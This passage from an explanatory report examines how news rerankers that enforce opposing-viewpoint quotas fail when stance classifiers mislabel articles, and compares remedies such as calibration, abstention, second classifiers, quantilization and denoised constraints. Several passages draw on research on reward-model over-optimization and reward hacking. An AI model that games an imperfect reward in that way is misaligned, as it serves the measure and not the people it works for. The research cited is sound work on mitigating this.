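The programs labelled five founders as Hispanic men, but all five were White or Asian. Precision for that label was therefore zero, and the places the algorithm reserved for Hispanic men went to other people. The list still included Hispanic men according to the guessed labels.

The chess ranking shows the same displacement on a larger scale. One program misclassified 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. After the correction, actual Hispanic men had a smaller share of the list than before. Actual women also received less attention than in the uncorrected ranking because of the men mislabelled as women, mentioned in connection with quotas.

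Another program made errors in the opposite direction, labelling three high-scoring Black founders as White or Asian. As a result, the algorithm treated Black men as missing from the top and moved two low-scoring Black founders to very high positions, which made Black men over-represented. In the equestrian ranking, some White women were labelled as Asian men and rose sharply. The correction also put Hispanic men in that ranking at a disadvantage they had not had before.

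The usual measure of ranking quality gave no warning of any of this. Ghosh and colleagues calculated it as

$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac1Z\sum_{i}\frac{s_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad Z=\sum_i\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the person at rank $i$. In the simulations it showed no significant drop, and in the chess ranking the corrections left it unchanged, whether they had achieved fairness or not. The formula contains no group labels, and swapping people with similar scores hardly affects it. Suppose five articles have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, and a reranker replaces the last with an article at 0.78. The measure goes from 0.870 to 0.864, whether the new article is a genuine opposing one or not. A site that watches only relevance will therefore conclude that its quota is nearly free, and it will be right about the cost and learn nothing about the benefit.

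Another of their measures, how far people move in the ranking, is somewhat informative. In the chess ranking, the algorithm moved people less far with guessed labels than with reliable ones. Men mislabeled as women already filled part of the women's share, so the ranking seemed to need less correction.

### How far the comparison with news goes

A quota of opposing articles fills with mislabelled ones because a column the reader agrees with, if labelled as opposing, outranks the genuine opposing articles. Similarly, men have most of the top ratings in chess, so a man mislabelled as a woman outranks nearly all the women.

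In some ways news is harder. Relevance scores, unlike chess ratings, differ by reader, so the mislabelled articles that suit a reader score higher for that reader. A recommender may show three to 20 articles, while Ghosh and colleagues' lists had 300 places, so a single error takes up much more of a news list. Their algorithm also required only each group's share of the pool, but a news quota often requires many times that share, as the one for Danish opposition parties did.

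In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Mistakes in the rankings of people often involve small groups. The results for Hispanic men depend on only five founders or 17 chess players, and another sample might have given different results. Opposing articles on a disputed issue are rarely that scarce. The harm also differs. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels unless they are extremely accurate, because errors can undermine the fairness the algorithm is supposed to guarantee and often harm vulnerable groups. A news reader who gets two genuine opposing articles instead of five loses some of the benefit, but may still be better off than with none.

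The advice therefore fits some news lists better than others. As in the quota examples, reranking with unreliable labels can still improve a list that has almost no opposing articles. But it can harm a list whose mix of viewpoints already matches the pool's, as happened to groups that the uncorrected rankings had treated fairly.

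## Reranking methods that allow for classifier error

A site that can't get a more accurate classifier can still change how the reranker uses the one it has. The 200 articles on the city charge can be used to compare the methods researchers have proposed. The classifier labelled 52 of them as opposing, 28 correctly. Of the five most relevant articles among the 52, only 0.75 on average (15%) were actually opposing.

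### Probabilities instead of labels

A label doesn't show the classifier's confidence, so one remedy is for the reranker to add up probabilities instead of counting labels. To aim for three articles that are actually opposing, it picks articles whose probabilities of being opposing add up to at least three. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the articles with a probability of 0.6 are opposing. To calibrate a classifier, a site has people label a random sample of articles, groups the sample by the classifier's score, and replaces the scores in each group with the share of its articles that people labeled opposing.

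Calibration mainly addresses regressional Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayes estimate for this, which adjusts a measured value for how common each true value is. In their example, the goal has a variance of 1 and the measure is always either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. An item that measures 10.5 almost certainly has a goal value of 0.5, while one that measures −8 must have a goal value of about 2. Sorting by the measure would pick the first item even though the second is better, a mistake that sorting by the Bayes estimate avoids.

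If a classifier's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every article, correcting for them shrinks all scores in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The reranker then picks the same articles as before, and the site gains only a more accurate estimate of how many are correctly classified. The errors of news classifiers rarely follow this pattern.

Even that estimate is wrong once the reranker selects articles. Suppose the classifier in the example outputs only labels. A random sample would show that 54% of the articles labelled as opposing really are, so each gets a probability of 0.54. These probabilities imply that 2.7 of the five displayed articles are opposing, but the actual number is 0.75. The 54% is correct for all 52 articles together but too high for the five that readers prefer, because the probability that a label is correct falls as relevance rises.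 In the quota example, it fell from 66% at a score of 0 to 9% at a score of 3.

Mehrotra and Celis require the probability that an item belongs to a group to take the item's score into account. They tested this by selecting 100 of 2,000 simulated job candidates using deliberately corrupted race labels. Black candidates in the simulation had unfairly low scores. The fairness measure is 1 when the selection matches the target shares exactly. It stayed above 0.94 at every level of corruption when the probabilities depended on each candidate's score and other attributes, but fell towards 0.74, the result with no fairness rule, when they depended only on the corrupted label.

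A similar mismatch arises when a site calibrates a classifier on one set of items and uses it to rank another. Mehrotra and Vishnoi calibrated a gender classifier on image search results for 96 occupations, then used it only for the 41 occupations in which one gender dominated the images. Among images that had a calibrated probability between 25% and 50% of showing a man, more than 75% showed one. A news site that calibrates on all its articles and then reranks only those on the city charge could get probabilities that are just as inaccurate.

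The fix is to calibrate on the articles the reranker is likely to pick, with relevance as a second input. A random sample contains too few of these articles. In a sample of 500, an average of only half an article would come from the top 0.1% of viewpoint scores, where most of the misread satire was in the earlier example. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports focusing on the top of the ranking. It analyzed reward models for language models and found that errors among the highest-quality answers harmed results far more than errors among poor ones, and that results were close to the best possible once the reward model ordered about the top 40% of answers correctly.

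Accurate probabilities also show how much relevance a reranker gives up by selecting articles that are more likely to be genuine. Labelled articles with a relevance of about 0.25 have a 60% chance of being genuine, so a selection of five would include three genuine articles on average. But 0.25 is barely above the average relevance of opposing articles, and the five most relevant labelled articles all score above 1.93.

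### Leaving out borderline articles

A classifier can also abstain, giving no label to articles near its decision boundary. This is meant to stop a reranker from filling its quota with articles just over the boundary. On the opinion scale used earlier, the classifier labelled an article as opposing if its estimated position was above 0.87. If it instead abstains unless the estimate is above 1.5, about 26 of the 52 labelled articles remain, and 18 of those actually oppose. Precision before any selection by relevance therefore rises from 54% to 68%.

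The result after selection depends on what relevance follows, as it did before.

| How the reranker picks five | Genuine, no abstaining | Genuine, estimates above 1.5 only |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 68% |
| Relevance follows the classifier's estimate | 31% | 52% |
| Relevance follows the true position | none | none |

In the last row, the reader supports the charge and the recommender estimates this accurately. The five most relevant articles now have an average true position of 0.16 instead of −0.40, but none of them opposes the charge. Abstaining removes an article only if its score is near the decision boundary, so an angry column that supports the charge and scores 2.5 stays in.

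When a reranker sorts by viewpoint score, a stricter cut-off can increase the share of misclassified articles among those it selects. In the example where the classifier misclassified one article in a hundred, raising the cut-off from 1.89 to 3.75 increased that share from 10% to 60%.

Abstaining also removes ten of the 28 genuine articles that the classifier had found. These ten tend to be the milder or subtler ones, which a committed supporter of the charge might have been most willing to read.

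### A second classifier

Confident errors are easier to catch with a different classifier than with a stricter threshold. Suppose the site adds one with the same error rates and shows an article as opposing only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the second classifier keeps 70% of the 28 genuine articles and 15% of the 24 false positives, which leaves 19.6 and 3.6. The cut-off for the five most relevant is then the $t$ that solves

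$$19.6\,[1-\Phi(t)]+3.6\,[1-\Phi(t-1)]=5$$

which gives $t\approx0.985$. About 16.2% of the genuine articles and 50.6% of the false positives exceed it, so the list contains 3.18 genuine articles and 1.82 false positives. The genuine share rises from 15% to about 64%.

If the second classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes no articles, and the share stays at 15%. Real classifiers fall between this case and full independence. The next table assumes that the second classifier repeats the first one's label on some fraction of the articles and judges the rest independently.

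| Articles on which the second classifier repeats the first one's label | Genuine articles left | False positives left | Genuine among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 3.6 | 64% |
| A quarter | 21.7 | 8.7 | 38% |
| Half | 23.8 | 13.8 | 25% |
| All | 28 | 24 | 15% |

A second classifier loses most of its benefit once a quarter of its labels are copies of the first's. Two classifiers trained on the same articles could easily overlap that much. If both have learned that the *Courier* opposes the charge, both will mislabel its guest column supporting the charge, and their agreement will make the wrong label look more reliable.

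There appears to be no published count of how often two stance classifiers mislabel the same news articles. Of the 160 articles in the example that don't oppose the charge, independent classifiers would both mislabel three or four, and identical ones would both mislabel 24. A site could find out which case is closer with fairly little work by having people label these articles.

Requiring both classifiers to agree also leaves fewer articles to choose from. If only 10 of the 200 articles opposed the charge, an average of 4.9 of them would pass both classifiers, too few to fill five slots even if the reranker picked every one.

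Instead of a veto, a reranker can subtract a penalty for disagreement. With several classifiers, the viewpoint score becomes

$$v(a)=\text{average score}-\kappa\times\text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three classifiers give the angry column in favour of the charge scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and give the shopkeeper's piece 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. The column has the higher average, 0.72 against 0.70. With $\kappa=1$ it drops to 0.42, and the shopkeeper's piece drops only to 0.66.

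*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) cites two studies of such ensembles as a remedy for over-optimized reward models. The paper itself studies a different source of error, the compression of a reward model into fewer bits, which can change which of two answers scores higher. It links these changes to how close the two scores were. Checking a classifier against a compressed copy of itself would take little compute, but by that reasoning it would mostly flag close calls and miss confident errors.

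Rerankers that learn from rewards can use uncertainty during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap between the measured reward and the true one, and its method is meant to weaken the system's updates where this gap is likely to be large. In the earlier example with a bonus for each click on an article labelled as opposing, that would mean a smaller bonus when classifiers disagree. The site would also have to raise the bonus above 2, because the mislabelled article gets more clicks. At a bonus of 3, the genuine article earns 16 points per 100 showings, and the mislabelled one earns 12 if the discount removes its bonus completely.

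### Drawing at random from the top

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed, limits how hard a system optimizes. The institute's summary, *New paper* (2015), describes a system that starts from a distribution of ordinary choices, sorts them by the measure being optimized, keeps the top share $f$ and picks one of those at random. For a news list, the ordinary choices could be the articles in the pool, and the measure could be the viewpoint score.

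The method comes with a bound. If the measure overestimates the goal by at most $c$ on average across ordinary choices, it overestimates the quantilizer's pick by at most

$$\frac{c}{f}$$

on average. In the worst case, all the overestimation sits in the top share, and the random draw spreads it evenly there. MIRI states the same result as a limit on cost, so drawing from the top 10% costs at most ten times as much as an ordinary choice, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much.

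The misread articles from the section on extreme scores were 1% of the pool, and the classifier overestimated them by 4 on average, so they contribute 0.04 to $c$. In a pool of 5,000, the five highest-scoring articles were 92% misread and had an average true opposition of 0.23. Five articles drawn at random from the top 5% would be about 19% misread, with an average true opposition of about 1.23. Misread articles can add at most 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 to the average overestimate in that selection, and the actual figure is just under that. Drawing from a fixed share of the pool, rather than a fixed number of top articles, also keeps the selection equally strict as the pool grows.

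The same idea applies to relevance in the quota example, where the most relevant labelled articles were the least genuine.

| Five articles chosen from the 52 labelled as opposing | Genuine among the five | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The five most relevant | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Five at random from the 20 most relevant | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Five at random from all 52 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Random choice can't exceed the precision of the labels, and here it sacrifices nearly all relevance to reach that precision. Readers who skip the list because nothing on it interests them see no opposing views.

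Randomness may also help when a ranking has to be fair to groups that the ranker can't identify. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) shuffled rankings at random, with large changes to the original order unlikely, and checked how balanced they were by housing type, which the rankers did not use. The paper reports that shuffling performed well under noisy conditions compared with LinkedIn's algorithm and another leading method, both of which balanced rankings by age and sex. The study did not involve news, and its rankings had 10 to 100 places, so random differences could even out more than they would in a list of five.

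Quantilization depends on the ordinary choices being mostly safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a model that has five possible outputs, whose initial probabilities range from 50% to 0.5%. The average true reward at the start is 0.31. In one version, the measure overrates the two rarest outputs, which are poor. As the number of draws increases, picking the best one raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it to about 0.10, while a method with a limited budget for changing the probabilities ends at 0.60. In the other version, the measure most overrates the most common output, and the limited method does worse than no optimization, with a true reward of 0.04 at a budget of two.

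News classifiers make both rare and common errors. Misread satire is rare, so choosing at random among the top-scoring articles protects against it. If a classifier assigns policy frames to sports reports and celebrity gossip, as the one used on Danish news probably did, a random draw from a frame's top-scoring articles would contain many errors, because such articles are very common.

Demski and Garrabrant add that it is unclear where a trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate $c$. They also warn that a smaller $f$ can seem to improve results until the system suddenly fails. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated situations. One reason is that the increase in risk multiplies with each pick. If drawing from the top 10% can make a bad pick ten times as likely as with ordinary choices, it can make three in a row a thousand times as likely.

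### Constraints that model label noise

The quota itself can allow for wrong labels. Mehrotra and Celis start from a selection problem in which each item $i$ has a value $w_i$, here its relevance, and a probability $q_i$ of belonging to a group, here the genuine opposing articles. Let $x_i$ be 1 if article $i$ makes the list of $n$ and 0 if not. Their "denoised" problem is

$$\max\sum_i w_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L-\delta n\le\sum_i q_i x_i\le U+\delta n,\;\;\sum_i x_i=n$$

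where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest acceptable numbers of genuine articles and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The algorithm proceeds in three steps:

1. It estimates $q_i$ for each article, given its relevance and whatever else the site knows about it.
2. It solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of articles. The solution contains at most as many fractions as there are groups.
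3. It rounds every fraction up to a whole article, so the list may be slightly longer than $n$.

With $p$ groups, the method guarantees a total relevance at least as high as the best list under the true labels. With probability at least

$$1-4p\,e^{-\delta^2n/3}$$

it achieves this while missing the quotas by at most $p+2\delta n$ articles and exceeding the list length by at most $p$.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for a short news list. With two groups, five slots and $\delta=1$, it gives 1 − 8 × 0.19, which is below zero. A site would need lists of roughly 1,300 articles to be 90% sure of missing the quota by no more than about a fifth of the list.

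Better algorithms can't remove this limit, because much of it comes from chance. If five articles each have an 80% chance of being genuine, fewer than four will be genuine about 26% of the time. Mehrotra and Vishnoi extend the approach to rankings, where a quota applies at every position. When two groups must have equal shares, their method places at most about $1+1/\sqrt{k}$ times a group's limit in the first $k$ places, ignoring logarithmic terms. They prove that no method can do much better. For example, if every item is equally likely to belong to either group, the first two items come from the same group half the time.

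In experiments, the methods do better than these guarantees. Mehrotra and Celis simulated 500 candidates, 40% of whom belonged to a minority. In the simulation, 40% of minority labels and 10% of majority labels were wrong. Selecting 100 candidates with no fairness rule scored 0.81 on their measure. Rules that treated the labels as correct scored below 0.7, and the denoised version scored above 0.92.

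Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method also scored higher than the rankers that trusted the labels, in rankings of 25 items. On the image search results, it scored about 0.81 and they scored at most 0.77, even though its probabilities were badly calibrated there. On the chess player data that Ghosh and colleagues had used, it scored about 0.67 and they scored about 0.61, which was still better than a ranking with no fairness rule. On simulated data, the method's ranking kept at least 98% of the maximum utility.

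Both methods assume that errors on different items are independent. That assumption fails when several news articles share a feature that misleads the classifier. If the *Courier* runs five reports on a public meeting and the classifier mistakes the paper's house style for opposition, it mislabels all five. Mehrotra and Vishnoi say that strategic or adversarial errors need other models, so the guarantee also does not cover publishers who tailor their articles to the classifier.

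### Reading the articles

An editor can check the labels directly. Suppose the editor reads down the 52 labelled articles in order of relevance until five genuine opposing ones have turned up. The relevance score of the fifth is the $t$ for which

$$28\,[1-\Phi(t)]=5$$

so $t\approx0.92$. Of the 24 false positives, $24\,[1-\Phi(0.92-1)]\approx12.8$ score above that, and the editor has to read about 18 articles in all. Without a classifier, the same search through the whole pool would take about 75 articles, and with two independent classifiers it would take about seven.

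The list then contains five genuine articles instead of 0.75, and each is among the most relevant in the pool. Relevance differs between readers but an article's stance doesn't, so the editor can serve every supporter of the charge by reading no more than the 52 articles. The method is limited by how quickly the editor can label articles and how many subjects the editor can cover. An election week brings hundreds of new articles on dozens of issues, and Patro and colleagues point out that media items may be relevant only for a short time, so a label that arrives a day late may be useless.

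A site that can't check articles before it shows them can audit them afterwards. It draws a random sample of the occasions on which readers saw an article as opposing, and people judge whether each article really argues against the position in question. The share that does is an estimate of precision among displayed articles. For a 95% margin of error $m$, the sample needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

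judgements, where $p$ is the precision itself. It is unknown in advance, so the safe choice is $p=0.5$, which gives 96 judgements for a margin of ten percentage points. If the site showed only 200 such articles, each equally often, 65 would be enough. If it showed 39, as the Danish quota for opposition parties may have done, it should read them all.

At five minutes per article, each of the two annotators needs a working day to label 96 articles. They shouldn't see the classifier's scores, and they need the whole text because headlines are often neutral. Lee and colleagues encouraged their annotators to read other articles on the same issue when a stance was ambiguous. Reporting disagreements also helps. If both annotators call 40 of 96 articles opposing and split on another 10, precision lies between 42% and 52%, depending on how the site counts disputed articles.

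That sample size is enough for a single check, but comparing two rerankers that differ by ten points would take almost 400 judgements for each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An audit of displayed articles can't show which genuine opposing articles the classifier missed, such as the 12 among the 148 articles without an opposing label. Finding those takes a separate sample of articles that the reranker passed over.

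The site can then retrain the classifier on these labels. They are unusually useful because they include the errors that the reranker tends to promote, such as the angry column in favour of the charge. But promoted articles are a skewed sample. In the example, only 15% of them are genuinely opposing, compared with 54% of all articles labelled opposing, so a classifier trained on them alone would apply that label too rarely. The site can correct for this by adding a random sample, or by weighting each article in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If promoted articles were ten times as likely as others to enter the training set, each should count a tenth as much.

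After retraining, the reranker will select articles that the new classifier still misclassifies, so the site has to repeat the audit with new articles that weren't used for training. Ideally, these articles also cover new issues, as those in the Korean test did.

### Being right only on average

Ghosh and colleagues object that rankers that take label uncertainty into account are fair only on average over many lists, so they can't guarantee that any particular list is fair. They consider this acceptable where little is at stake, as in online dating, but unacceptable in a search for job candidates. A candidate who misses the shortlist because of a wrong label gains nothing when the next search favours someone else.

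They also argue that even if a site knows the error rate for every group, the highest one determines how many lists the ranker must produce before they are fair on average.

The objection is weaker for news because readers get a new list every day. The reranker with two independent classifiers fills a slot with a genuine opposing article 64% of the time, so on about one day in 17 a reader would get at most one such article among the five. Over 30 days, the same reader would get about 96 in 150 slots, and almost always between 84 and 108. Some of the fairness methods that Patro and colleagues review deliberately add up exposure over many rankings so that a later list can make up for an earlier one.

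Repetition averages out only the errors that change from day to day. If the classifier mistakes angry columns for opposition every day, and the recommender keeps preferring them, the share of genuine opposition articles stays near 15%, or about 22 articles in the month. Averaging also works only if readers come back. Someone who opens the site once, the evening before a vote on the city charge, sees a single list, with no later lists to offset its errors.

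The group that the classifier measures worst also remains a problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized fewer than half of the supportive Korean articles, so readers who oppose a policy would wait longer for a fair average than readers who support it, or would never reach one. Frame quotas have 15 groups, and a site would have to wait for the rarest and vaguest.

Writers are more like job candidates. The shopkeeper's piece about the high street may be worth reading for three days, and if the classifier labels it neutral, later lists won't bring it back. It is easier to compensate readers for a bad list, but the site first has to know that the list was bad. The classifier counts five opposing articles every day, so the site has to learn this from people who have read them.
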